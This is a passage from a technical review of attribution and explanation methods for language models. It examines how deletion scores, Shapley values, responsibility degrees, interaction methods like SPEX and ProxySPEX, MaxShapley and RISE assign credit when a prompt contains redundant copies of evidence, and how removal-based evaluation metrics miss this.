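| old dose | −1 | −0.8 |
| four irrelevant sentences | −0.1 to 0 | −0.1 to 0 |

Suppose a program keeps the five highest-scoring of these ten sentences. If it ranks them by Shapley value, it keeps all five that support the answer. Using deletion scores instead, it keeps two of those five and then has to choose three more from five sentences tied at 0, three of which are irrelevant.

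The researchers constructed this example to expose the weakness, so it doesn't show how often such cases occur. Results on the benchmark were nearly equal, which suggests that few of its supporting sentences had full substitutes, at least as measured by this network. The training also favoured Shapley values, because it rewarded the network for giving supporting sentences higher Shapley values than the rest. Since the network is separate from the language model that writes the answer, its scores indicate which sentences should help, but a particular language model may have used others.

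### Retraining the model

The last kind of instability comes from the model itself. If two features carry the same information, training can produce a model that relies mostly on either one, with equal accuracy. Scores can therefore differ between two such models even when they are correct for each.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turned this into a theorem in May 2026. It concerns rankings of features by their overall importance to a model, such as their average absolute SHAP value over a dataset. The theorem defines three properties:

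- A ranking is *faithful* to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's scores do.
- It is *stable* if the same ranking applies to every model that the training procedure can produce.
- It is *complete* if it decides every pair, with no ties.

The only assumption, which the paper calls the Rashomon property, is that for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce one model that scores the first higher and another that scores the second higher. Under this assumption, no ranking has all three properties.

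Suppose one model scores income above debt and another scores debt above income. A complete ranking must put one input first, say income. A stable ranking must then put income first for both models, but a faithful ranking must put debt first for the second. So no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful at once. A computer has checked this proof in the Lean proof language.

A single ranking of features cannot match two models that rank them differently, so the main question is whether the theorem's assumption holds. Caraker and colleagues argue that it does whenever the training procedure is random and treats the correlated features symmetrically. Correlation alone is not enough. In a set of loan records, the applicant's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but retraining never changed their order because age contributed about three times as much. In a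 breast-cancer dataset, two measurements of cell size had a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their order differed in 48 per cent of comparisons between models.

To find out how common this is, Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets. They used XGBoost, which builds a sequence of decision trees, to train 20 models on each dataset, changing only the random seed. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for at least one pair of correlated features, more than 10 per cent of the models disagreed with the majority about which feature mattered more. Fifty-two datasets, or 68 per cent, were unstable.

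They call this a conservative lower bound, since 20 models will often miss a pair whose true rate of disagreement is close to 10 per cent. But the method can also overcount. By their calculation, a pair with a true rate of only 5 per cent has a 7.5 per cent chance of crossing the threshold, and one such pair is enough to make the whole dataset count as unstable. Datasets with many features have many pairs, which may partly explain why 35 per cent of datasets with fewer than 20 features counted as unstable, compared with 93 per cent of the rest. The survey is good evidence that many datasets contain at least one unstable pair, but not that 68 per cent of rankings are unreliable as a whole.

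Another experiment separated the effect of retraining from that of sampling noise. The researchers ran Kernel SHAP 20 times on one small neural network, each time with a different random sample of background data, and 47 of 435 feature pairs were unstable. Across 20 separately trained networks, 380 pairs were unstable, so more sampling would have fixed only a small part of the disagreement.

Their remedy gives up completeness. They average the scores over many trained models and report a tie when two features are too close to separate. This suits someone studying the data, but not someone who needs an explanation of one model's decision, like the rejected loan applicant discussed earlier. That model's scores aren't wrong just because a retrained model might produce different ones.

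The theorem assumes only that two models rank the features in opposite orders, so it applies to text as well as tables. It is less clear whether models of text meet that assumption. An income column means the same thing in every row, so a model can learn from thousands of examples to rely on income or on a column correlated with it. A text classifier can likewise learn to rely on "superb" or "masterpiece" if the two words often occur together. B1 and B2, however, may appear together in only one prompt. In that case, training cannot have taught a model to prefer B1 itself, but it may have taught a general tendency, such as relying on the first of two copies. Two language models with opposite tendencies would meet the theorem's assumption for that prompt.

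There is little direct evidence for text. Caraker and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, on film reviews with five random seeds and ranked the tokens by how much attention they received. The order was unstable for 14.5 per cent of neighbouring pairs, including "not" and "bad". However, a pair counted as unstable if just one of the five models ordered it differently, and the average correlation between the full rankings was 0.96. Caraker and colleagues call the result preliminary because attention weights are not SHAP values and tokens do not form correlated groups the way columns in a table do.

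*Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) found that explanations stayed fairly stable across fine-tuning runs on a simple task in which one word determined the label. Such stability is expected when the decisive word has no substitute, although the study traced relevance back through the network rather than removing words. Neither experiment tested whether different language models rely on different copies of a fact in a prompt.

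This source of instability doesn't affect users of a finished language model until the developer replaces the model. The scores for B1 and B2 may then swap even if the new model gives the same answer, and the old scores may still have been correct for the old model.

### Typing errors

Typing errors also change scores, even when the input has no redundancy, because the model may read the altered text differently. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* points out that even small edits to text can severely affect a prediction, whereas some edits to an image barely change the prediction. If each token is a unit, a typo can also add units by splitting a word into more tokens.

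Suppose the prompt contains A and B1, and someone mistypes "1932" as "1392" in B1. The model no longer has the right date, so B1's score for the answer "1932" should fall. The typo also lowers v(N), which one run of the model on the new prompt is enough to detect. If the prompt also contains B2, the model may switch to B2 and still answer "1932". Then v(N) hardly changes, but B2's deletion score rises from 0 to 1 because B1 can no longer substitute for it.

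A harmless typo such as "opned" might slightly change which copy the model relies on more when both are present, and so reverse the order of two shares that were based on tiny drops. The effect of deleting both copies would stay about the same. Averaging the scores over several misspelled versions of the prompt would smooth out this variation, but it would not bring the date's Shapley share back from 1/3 to 1/2, because every version would still contain two copies.

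## Why tests by removal share the same blind spot

Attribution scores are hard to check because nobody has a list of the correct ones, so researchers usually remove the units that a method ranked highest and see how much the output changes. A catalogue of evaluation metrics from DFKI, a German AI research centre, lists more than 70 papers that test explanations by altering inputs. Pham and colleagues found that such tests can favour methods that remove text in the same way the tests do. The tests also have trouble with copies, for the same reason that single-unit deletion does.

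### Removing the highest-scoring units

Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the *top-k log-probability drop*, which *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* lists among the existing metrics for context attribution. If v is the log-probability of the original response and T is the set of the k highest-scoring units, then

top-k drop = v(N) − v(N without T)

A larger drop counts as better. When k is 1, the drop is the top-ranked unit's deletion score, so no method can score higher than single-unit deletion, however badly deletion handles copies.

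In the earlier prompt with two full statements of the date, the probability of "1932" is 0.990 with both copies and 0.05 with neither. Deleting only the first copy lowers it by 0.010, and deleting only the second lowers it by 0.002. This example adds a sentence about the paint, whose deletion lowers the probability by 0.004, and assumes that these small drops add up as long as one copy remains. Single-unit deletion ranks the paint above the second copy. The table compares it with a method that ranks the second copy first, then the first copy, then the paint.

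| Units removed (k) | Drop for single-unit deletion | Drop for the method that ranks both copies above the paint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.014 | 2.99 |
| 3 | 2.99 | 2.99 |

With k = 1, single-unit deletion looks five times better, although the other method found both copies. The advantage of finding both shows only at k = 2. In general, a method that ranks every copy first gets little credit for it until k reaches the number of copies. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used k = 1, 3 and 5. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) gives results for k = 1 and 3, and neither value is large enough to remove every copy of a fact that a prompt states four times.

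A larger k doesn't help if some other unit is necessary. In the prompt with A, B1 and B2, removing A is enough to lose the answer. Any method that ranks A first therefore gets the full drop for every k, whatever scores it gives B1 and B2, the two copies of the date.

### Keeping only the highest-scoring units

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, introduced a benchmark of seven text datasets with two removal metrics. If R is the set of units that an explanation picks out and v is the probability of the predicted label, then

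comprehensiveness = v(N) − v(N without R)

sufficiency = v(N) − v(R)

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the important text should damage the prediction. Sufficiency, despite its name, should be low, because the important text alone should almost preserve the prediction. If a method scores every token, R contains the top-scoring tokens, and their number is set to the average number that people marked per text in that dataset.

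These are the results for the three-sentence Harlow Bridge prompt with the paint sentence added, using 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise:

| Sentences picked out | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| A and the paint | 1 | 1 |
| B1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B1 | 1 | 0 |
| A, B1 and B2 | 1 | 0 |

Sufficiency is more useful here than the top-k drop because it shows that A alone lacks something the model needs. But one copy of the date is enough for a perfect result, so neither metric can show whether an explanation found the other copy.

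When each copy contains the whole answer, selecting one copy gives sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores that are both close to 0. That combination is a useful warning that the selected text and the remaining text are each enough for the answer. It can also occur when the model can produce the answer from its training alone, so v(∅) needs checking too. Averaging each metric separately over a dataset hides which examples had this combination.

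### The area over the perturbation curve

Researchers can avoid choosing a single k by removing units one after another, from the highest score to the lowest, and averaging the drops. For d units, this average is the *area over the perturbation curve*:

AOPC = (1/d) × the sum, for i = 1 to d, of [v(N) − v(N without the top i units)]

DeYoung and colleagues use a shorter version with five cut-offs, from the top 1 per cent of tokens to the top 50 per cent.

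Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized AOPC*, show that the best attainable score depends on the model. They compare two small models with four inputs, all equal to 1:

OR model: 0.7 × (x₁ or x₂) + 0.3 × (x₃ or x₄)

AND model: 0.7 × (x₁ and x₂) + 0.3 × (x₃ and x₄)

In the AND model, removing x₁ and then x₃ gives drops of 0.7 and 1, and the drop stays at 1 for the last two steps, so the average is 0.925. In the OR model, the first removal never changes anything. The best order removes x₁ and x₂ before the other pair, giving drops of 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1, which average 0.6. Even a perfect ranking therefore gets a lower score when inputs are redundant.

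In the OR model, the metric does show that single-unit deletion ranks the inputs poorly. Deletion gives all four inputs a score of 0, and breaking the ties at random gives an average AOPC of about 0.42. Shapley values are 0.35 for each input in the first pair and 0.15 for each in the second, which gives the best order and an AOPC of 0.6.

To see how much the limits vary in trained models, Edin and colleagues tried every possible order on Yelp reviews of up to 12 words. The highest attainable AOPC was around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp and 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews. It also varied from one review to another. A score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the second model but poor for the first. Their remedy puts every score on a scale from the worst possible order to the best:

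normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

The lower limit in the OR model is 0.325, so random tie-breaking gets a normalised score of 1/3 and Shapley values get 1.

Normalisation changed the rankings of models much more than the rankings of attribution methods. Across five datasets and both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the rank correlation between the original and normalised results was 0.25 to 1.0 for models and 0.81 to 0.99 for methods. The limits for a given model and input are the same for every method, so normalisation can't reorder the methods on one input, though it can change their averages over many inputs. Comparisons between models are less reliable without normalisation, and Edin and colleagues found eleven studies that had made them this way.

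Trying every order is impossible for longer texts, so they use a beam search, which extends only the most promising partial orders. Keeping five was enough for most datasets, but a set of news articles needed 1,000. They suspect that some words in these articles have an effect only when removed together. Copies would cause this problem, as they do for Mueller's greedy search. The estimated upper limit would then be too low and the normalised score too high.

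### Predicting random removals

The *linear datamodeling score* (LDS) tests whether attribution scores predict the effects of many random removals. For each random subset of the units, the prediction is the sum of its units' scores. The LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual probabilities of the response.

In the prompt with two full copies and the paint sentence, single-unit deletion has an LDS of 0.96 over all eight subsets. Its scores add up to only 0.016, but removing all three sentences lowers the probability by 0.94. The LDS doesn't reflect this gap because it depends only on the order of the predictions, which is nearly right. In a longer prompt, noise in the scores of irrelevant sentences could easily make the order wrong, but a high LDS doesn't rule out a large joint effect that the scores don't show.

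Sensitivity-n, a stricter test from Ancona and colleagues, also compares sizes. It requires the scores of any n units to add up to the effect of removing those units together. Edin and colleagues point out that no scores can meet this requirement for every n when either of two inputs is enough to produce the output. Each score must be 0 to match the single removals, but the two must add up to 1 to match the joint removal. Failing this test therefore doesn't show that one method is worse than another.

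### Removing and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, objected that removal tests run models on unfamiliar inputs. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in a set of photographs, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7 to 0.5 per cent. A new classifier trained on such pictures reached 63.5 per cent, so most of the fall came from unfamiliarity. Their alternative, *remove-and-retrain* (ROAR), is to train new models without the top-ranked inputs and see whether accuracy falls further than after random removal. Pham and colleagues later used this kind of test on film reviews.

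The dimension 31 experiment suggests that retraining makes copies a bigger problem. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until the test has removed every fully redundant input. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, give the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." If the original classifier relies only on "great", an accurate explanation will rank that word first. But when the test removes "great" and trains a new classifier, that classifier can learn from "liked", and the accurate explanation looks no better than a random one.

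Recursive ROAR addresses this by recomputing the scores with the new model after each round of removal, so "liked" should then score highest and be removed next. On artificial data with four interchangeable informative inputs out of 16, the recursive test matched the correct removal order, unlike ordinary ROAR. On long, repetitive hospital notes about diabetes, gradient scores beat random removal only in the recursive test. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) also recomputes the scores but avoids retraining by fine-tuning the model on masked text beforehand.

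Recomputing the scores after each removal can let a method pass the test without making its original scores more informative. In the prompt with two full copies, single-unit deletion removes the first copy, then gives the second a score of 0.93 and removes it next. Deletion passes the test, but someone who computed the scores only once would still see 0.010 and 0.002 for the two copies. With retraining, the result also describes a type of model and a task, as Madsen and colleagues note, rather than the particular model a user wants to explain.

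### Building the answer in

Other tests start from a model whose workings are known. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) set every weight of an image network by hand so that it counted pixels of certain colours. Designing the data alone would not have determined which features the network used. In one of their experiments, a trained network reached 100 per cent accuracy using objects at the edge of the picture and ignored equally informative ones in the centre.

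They also used the hand-built network to check the removal metrics. When they ranked attribution methods by how fast the output fell as pixels were removed, the ranking had a correlation of 0.61 with the true one. The correlation dropped to 0.47 when the network reacted unpredictably to unfamiliar colours. But every relevant pixel here changes the output, so the experiment can't show how either the methods or the metrics handle pixels that can substitute for each other.

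Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, built networks that check whether a string contains certain pairs of letters in order, such as an "a" somewhere before a "b". In "aacb", either "a" can form the pair with "b". One network keeps counts of the letters and pairs it has seen, and single-unit deletion gave both copies of "a" a score of 0. We know that the network registered both because Hao set its weights.

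Hao also repeatedly removed the highest-scoring letter, recalculating the scores each time, until the string contained none of the pairs. For the counting network, using deletion scores meant removing 61.8 per cent of the average string, compared with 42.7 per cent for the best possible order. Using integrated gradients, which averages gradients between a blank input and the real one, meant removing 47.5 per cent. However, this test would not reveal the error on "aacb", because deletion removes "b" first, which immediately destroys the only pair.

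### Planting evidence in real text

Hand-built networks are far simpler than language models. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (*Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, 2021) instead inserted special tokens into real texts and made those tokens determine the label. On texts with the tokens, classifiers trained on the altered data were at least 99.7 per cent accurate, while classifiers trained on the original data were right half the time. The first group had clearly learned to use the tokens, so a good attribution method should rank them highest.

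In all three of their designs, the label depended on every planted token, so these experiments don't test copies. A researcher could test copies by planting two tokens that each determine the label, and also testing the model with each token alone and with neither. If either token is enough on its own, an explanation that ranks only one of them highly has missed a substitute. As with B1 and B2, this still wouldn't show which token the model used. Nematov and colleagues' near-duplicate documents are a similar test for prompts.

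Some planted tests check only for false credit. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), for example, adds irrelevant features to see whether they get low scores. Deleting one unit at a time can pass such a test and still give every copy of the relevant evidence a score of 0.

Grammar can also supply an expected answer. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) uses annotated sentences in which a verb must agree with its subject. But natural sentences can contain substitutes for the subject. In "The keys that were on the table are missing", both "keys" and "were" indicate that the main verb should be plural. If a model relied on "were", a test that accepts only the subject would count an accurate explanation as wrong.

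### Agreement with people

DeYoung and colleagues also compare explanations with text that people marked as evidence, for instance by counting the tokens the two share. They note that people often mark enough evidence to justify an answer, but not all of it. If an annotator marks B1 and the explanation contains B2, the mismatch counts as an error even though the two sentences are equally good evidence. For some datasets, the researchers therefore asked annotators to mark all the evidence, which makes it possible to check whether an explanation includes every copy.

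Even complete annotations describe only the text, and a model may ignore a sentence that every annotator marked. Agreement with annotators can therefore show that an explanation found every copy of a fact, but not that the model could have used each one. On film reviews, attention weights agreed with the human markings better than LIME did, scoring 0.42 against 0.28 on a measure of how highly each method ranked the marked words, but LIME scored better on comprehensiveness, 0.19 against 0.13.

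## Scores designed for redundant inputs

In the three-sentence Harlow Bridge prompt, single-unit deletion gives A a score of 1 and each copy of the date a score of 0. Researchers have proposed several other scores, which give each copy a value from 0 to 1/2. These values differ mainly because the scores measure different things.

The most direct repair deletes several units together. For a group of units G,

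score(G) = v(N) − v(N without G)

The pair B1 and B2 scores 1, the same as A. The pair's score shows whether the answer depends on the date at all, which is what *One Fact, Many Places* used it for. Scoring each group takes only one extra run, but the investigator has to know which units belong together.

### Sets that are enough by themselves

Another approach looks for text that is enough to produce the output, rather than text the output requires. *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) defines a *sufficient input subset* as a set S for which v(S) reaches a chosen threshold τ, while no smaller set inside S does. The example has two such subsets, {A, B1} and {A, B2}. Both contain A, and either copy can supply the date.

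If adding text never destroys the answer, a deletion removes the answer exactly when it takes at least one sentence from every sufficient set. Deleting A does this, and so does deleting B1 and B2 together.

Trying every set is infeasible for a long input, so Carter and colleagues use a shortcut:

1. Mask the unit whose absence lowers the output least, and repeat until every unit is masked.
2. Put the units back in reverse order until the output reaches τ. These units form the first set.
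3. Set them aside and repeat the search on the remaining units, stopping when those units together no longer reach τ.

In the example, masking either copy first leaves the answer unchanged. Suppose the procedure masks B1. Masking either A or B2 would now remove the answer, so step 2 restores both and the first set is {A, B2}. Only B1 remains, and it can't produce the answer alone, so the search ends without finding {A, B1}.

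It misses that set because each unit can belong to only one set, and both sets need A. Carter and colleagues chose this restriction to limit computation and keep the list short. Their method guarantees that masking all the sets it found changes the decision, but someone who sees only {A, B2} could easily conclude that B1 is irrelevant. Running the search again without B2 would correct this. If each copy contained the whole answer, one search would find both copies.

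For 98 sentences, the first step takes 98 + 97 + … + 1 = 4,851 runs, although the runs within each round can happen in parallel.

Carter and colleagues tested the method on LSTM networks that predicted ratings of a beer's aroma, appearance and palate from written reviews. They compared it with LIME, integrated gradients and masking one word at a time. When every method kept the same number of words, the words chosen by the other methods often failed to reach the threshold. When the other methods could add words until they reached it, their sets were significantly larger. The test favours a method that searches for small sufficient sets, but it shows that the highest-scoring words may not reach the threshold when kept together.

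One review contained three separate sets of words, each enough for a positive aroma prediction. The sentences that people had marked as evidence were often not enough for the LSTM. Sets found for the LSTM were also usually not enough for a second network trained on the same reviews, so whether a set is enough depends on the model as well as the text.

A sufficient set may also make no sense to a person. Input reduction, a similar method from Feng and colleagues, cut one question down to the single word "did". The sufficient-set method returns no sets if the fully masked input already reaches τ, as it would for a model that had memorized the bridge's opening date.

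### Degrees of responsibility

A list of sets does not give each unit a number. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed one in 2004, using elections as an example. If a candidate wins 11–0, no single vote decided the result, but it seems wrong to say that none of the voters caused it. Their *degree of responsibility* is

responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that must change before the outcome depends on the one in question. At 11–0, five other voters must switch before one vote decides the election, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. At 6–5, every winning vote is decisive and has a responsibility of 1.

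For a prompt, k is the number of other units that must be deleted before deleting unit i removes the answer. Deleting A alone removes the answer, so A gets 1. Deleting B1 removes the answer only once B2 has been deleted, and vice versa, so each gets 1/2. Deleting a sentence about the bridge's paint never removes the answer, so that sentence gets 0. When the output is either right or wrong, the units with positive scores are exactly those that pass the NESS test. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares that test with the definition of causation behind this score.

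With three copies of the date, each copy gets 1/3 and A still gets 1. The score therefore measures how much backup a unit has, and repeating the date does not raise A's score. The scores in this prompt add up to 2, so they are not shares of the effect.

Chockler and Halpern also consider pre-emption. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If the description includes only who threw and whether the bottle broke, Suzy and Billy each get 1/2. If it also includes whose rock hit the bottle, Suzy gets 1/2 and Billy gets 0. The values of v correspond to the first description, so B1 and B2 each get 1/2 whichever one the model used.

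The method also requires a clear criterion for whether the answer has survived. When the output is a probability, someone has to choose a threshold, and a different threshold can change k. Finding k can also take a lot of computation, because it means searching through combinations of other units.

### Interactions between units

Interaction scores describe how the effects of units combine. Any value function can be written as a sum of products, with one term for each group of units. Multiplying out the formula for the three-sentence prompt gives

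v = a·b₁ + a·b₂ − a·b₁·b₂

The negative term marks the redundancy. There is no term for B1 and B2 without A, because the copies do nothing without the link. Whether two units appear redundant therefore depends on what else is in the prompt. For units i and j and a set R of other units, the interaction is

v(R with i and j) − v(R with i) − v(R with j) + v(R)

| Pair | R is empty | Average over all R | R contains the third sentence |
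|---|---|---|---|
| A and B1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| A and B2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| B1 and B2 | 0 | −1/2 | −1 |

The last column gives the hidden joint effect with its sign reversed. Testing pairs only in an otherwise empty prompt would show that A works with each date, but not that the dates can replace each other.

The sign of an interaction doesn't reliably indicate redundancy. If two sentences each rule out an answer, they are redundant, but their interaction is positive because both lower the output. The sign also alternates with group size, so with three copies of the date, the term for all three is positive.

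The number of groups is a bigger obstacle. A context of 98 sentences has about 68 million groups of five. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) avoids checking them all by assuming that only a few interactions are large. It uses a Fourier expansion, in which the sign of each group's term depends on whether an even or odd number of its units are present. Small errors in the model's outputs stay small in this expansion, whereas they can grow in the product formula. The results can then be converted to the product form.

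The search for large terms works roughly as follows:

1. Run the model on masks chosen so that the unknown terms combine into a limited number of sums. If few terms are large, many sums will contain only one large term.
2. Repeat the runs with selected units switched from present to absent or the reverse. Each switch changes a term's sign or leaves it alone, depending on the units in its group, so the pattern of signs identifies the group.
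3. Subtract the terms found so far and search the sums again.

The switches follow an error-correcting code, so the method can identify a group even if some signs are wrong.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 160 film reviews with DistilBERT and on 100 questions each from HotpotQA and DROP with Llama-3.2-3B. DROP contains questions that require operations such as counting or addition over a paragraph. They measured how well each explanation predicted the model's outputs under 10,000 new random masks. On long inputs, SPEX scored up to about 20 per cent higher on this measure than methods that give each unit one score. For one HotpotQA question with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction SPEX found was among exactly the three sentences that people had labelled as necessary.

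SPEX needs about 20,000 runs for an input with 100 units. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced this number in *ProxySPEX* by using another regularity. When a group has a large Fourier term, the groups formed by leaving out one of its units usually have large terms too. In two tasks, this held for more than 80 per cent of the smaller groups they checked.

ProxySPEX runs the language model on random masks and fits gradient-boosted trees, a sum of many small decision trees, to the outputs. It then calculates the interactions from the trees without running the language model again. Unlike a linear surrogate, one small tree can represent the Harlow Bridge prompt exactly, by checking for A, then B1, then B2 if B1 is missing.

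Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on film reviews, HotpotQA, DROP and captioned photographs. It predicted the model's outputs about 15 to 25 per cent better than a LASSO surrogate, the type that ContextCite uses, and matched SPEX with about a tenth of the model runs. Removing the units ProxySPEX selected also changed the output over 20 per cent more than removing those the LASSO selected.

For 98 sentences, the tested budgets come to roughly 1,300 to 5,200 runs, compared with 32 for ContextCite. The extra runs help when a sentence is repeated, because they include more cases where every copy is missing. If each sentence has an even chance of being kept, all five copies of a sentence will be missing about 40 times in 1,300 runs on average, but only once in 32.

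These text experiments show that interactions matter, but they don't show how many come from repeated facts. The evidence from images is more direct. Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to the training data of an image classifier and found redundant interactions between very similar pictures. They warn that the trees may work poorly when large interactions are not accompanied by smaller ones, and that people find long lists of interactions hard to interpret.

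### The best source for each point

Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MaxShapley*, set out to divide payments among publishers whose pages supply the answers of AI search engines. They put the overlap between sources into the value function itself. A language model splits the finished answer into key points and rates how well each source supports each point. The value of a set of sources S is

U(S) = Σ over key points j of wⱼ × (the highest support for j from any source in S)

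where wⱼ is the weight of the point. A second source that supports a point equally well adds nothing to the total.

This function also makes exact Shapley values easy to calculate. If two sources support a point with ratings of 0.6 and 1, they split the first 0.6 equally and the higher-rated source gets the remaining 0.4, so their scores are 0.3 and 0.7.

Suppose the key points in the Harlow Bridge prompt are that the bridge is also called the Iron Span and that the Iron Span opened in 1932. If both points have equal weight, A, which gives the other name, scores 1/2, and each of the two copies of the date scores 1/4. A third copy would reduce each copy's score to 1/6 and leave A at 1/2. With ordinary Shapley values, each added copy would increase A's share.

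But the result depends on how the model splits up the answer. It might treat "The Harlow Bridge opened in 1932" as a single point, which none of the three sentences fully supports alone. If it rated the two dates highly and A at 0, the link would get no credit. A score that takes only the best source for each point cannot represent support that requires two sources together.

MaxShapley also measures how well each source supports the answer, rather than how much the source contributed to producing it. The rating model reads the sources and the answer, but MaxShapley never reruns the search model with sources removed. A page that the search model didn't use can therefore get full credit for supporting the answer. That may be reasonable for payments, but the scores don't show which sources caused the answer.

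Patel and colleagues tested MaxShapley on 295 questions, each with six sources: 100 from HotpotQA, 100 from MuSiQUE and 95 from MS MARCO. Two people relabelled which sources were relevant. With GPT-4.1 nano, an older small model, MaxShapley's top sources on MuSiQUE overlapped with the human labels at 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. MaxShapley used 5.4 per cent of the tokens needed to compute exact Shapley values by generating answers repeatedly. Kernel SHAP needed about 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley for a similar result.

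Its rankings agreed strongly with those exact Shapley values on HotpotQA and MuSiQUE, and moderately on MS MARCO. The comparison is imperfect because the exact values depend on a language model grading a new answer for every set of sources. Two answers that meant the same thing to people received average grades of 0.3 and 1.0. Comparing the rankings with human relevance labels avoids that problem but doesn't test whether the method divides credit sensibly among copies.

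The method limits the total credit for a repeated point, but a publisher could still gain a larger share of that credit by posting a second copy, as with ordinary Shapley values. Removing duplicates before scoring would prevent this.

### Information given everything else

*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, from February 2026, proposes a score called RISE, for Redundancy-Insensitive Scoring of Explanation. It has no connection with the 2018 method for explaining image models that has the same acronym. RISE scores a unit by the information it adds once all the other units are known:

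Δᵢ = I(Cᵢ; T | all other units)

RISE(Cᵢ) = Δᵢ / (the sum of Δ over all units)

Cᵢ is the content of unit i and T is the model's prediction. I stands for mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

B1 and B2 are exact copies, so neither adds information once the other is known. The paper states as a corollary that two exact duplicates both score 0. In the example, A scores 1 and the copies score 0, as they do under single-unit deletion.

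Other passages in the paper describe a different result. In one example, two people give the same directions to a café and a third person gives different ones. According to the paper, the explanation should mainly credit the first person and give the second almost nothing. But the formula treats the first two people identically, so it can't favour one of them without a further rule, such as giving all the credit to whichever copy comes first.

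The paper's claim about stability has a similar conflict. According to one proposition, adding a redundant unit leaves the scores of the original units unchanged. If A and B1 add equal amounts of information, each has a RISE score of 1/2. Adding B2, which is redundant with B1, changes A's score to 1 and B1's to 0. If the prompt instead contains two copies of a sentence with the whole answer, every Δ is 0, so there is nothing to divide into shares.

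A score of 0 is also harder to interpret with RISE than with deletion. Mutual information is averaged over many prompts and depends on how well the other units predict the missing one. As with conditional removal, a score of 0 can therefore mean that the unit was predictable rather than that the model could do without it.

The main experiments used GPT-2, a model from 2019, and questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. The researchers duplicated, paraphrased or reordered parts of the prompt in ways that left the output unchanged, then measured how much the scores moved:

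| Measure | Attention | Perturbation | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| agreement between rankings (higher is better) | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| overlap between the top five units (higher is better) | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| splitting of credit among duplicates (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

RISE came last on both measures of stability. Although its main purpose is to avoid splitting credit, it split credit more than attention did and less than perturbation did.

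In a second test, on 30 examples with overlapping passages, RISE and single-unit deletion had identical results. Both had an average gap of 3.79 (standard deviation 5.48) between the effects of removing the top two and bottom two units, and a splitting score of 0.0139 (standard deviation 0.0749). The two methods most likely produced the same scores in this test. Both improved on attention by the same amount, although the paper presents the results as RISE fixing a failure of earlier methods.

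An appendix gives much better results for RISE, with ranking agreement between 0.69 and 0.74 and splitting between 0.06 and 0.10. The paper describes these as its main results broken down by type of change. However, the main results give a ranking agreement of 0.31, and figures between 0.69 and 0.74 can't average to that, so the two sets of results can't both describe the same measurements.

The paper responds to the low stability figure by arguing that high stability can be misleading. In its example, perturbation gives the question 92 per cent of the credit because removing the question disrupts the answer whatever the documents contain. A ranking that always puts the question first is stable but doesn't show which document mattered. The paper also argues that RISE's rankings should change when copies appear, because RISE moves credit away from copies.

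The first point is correct, since a method that gave every prompt the same ranking would be perfectly stable but useless. But investigators can avoid this problem by keeping the question in place and scoring only the documents. The question's high score is also correct, because the model needs the question to answer. RISE gave the question a score of almost 0, which is hard to reconcile with its definition. A paragraph can answer many different questions, so knowing the question usually adds much information about the answer.

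The second point explains why some instability is acceptable, but it conflicts with the proposition that redundant text leaves the other scores unchanged. It also weakens the paper's case for RISE, which depends partly on the claim that existing scores shift too much. These experiments give little reason to prefer RISE to single-unit deletion, although low stability doesn't prove that RISE is wrong.

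The same quantity is more useful alongside other measures. Zheng, Kalaev and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting RAG Retrievers*, use it to compare search methods, and treat a value near 0 as a sign that a method is redundant given the others. They also report Shapley values and a measure of redundancy for each pair:

redundancy(i, j) = I(Y; Xᵢ) − I(Y; Xᵢ | Xⱼ)

Here Y is a target score for each passage, based on how well the passage supports the known answer, and Xᵢ contains the scores from search method i. If two methods carry the same useful information, the first term is large and the second is 0. If method i is useless, both terms are 0. The extra measure therefore separates redundant methods from useless ones, which the RISE formula alone can't do. Zheng and colleagues found that graph-based search methods largely duplicated one another, while the keyword search BM25 added different information.

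The RISE paper also includes a version for groups, which measures what all the units in a group jointly contribute. If B1 and B2 form one group, this version recovers the information about the date. As with group removal, someone must identify the copies first.

### Zero, a share or the whole fact

The methods that give numerical scores treat the copies in three ways:

| Treatment of the copies | Method | A | B1 | B2 |
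|---|---|---|---|---|
| no credit | single-unit deletion, RISE | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| divided credit | Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| divided credit | degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
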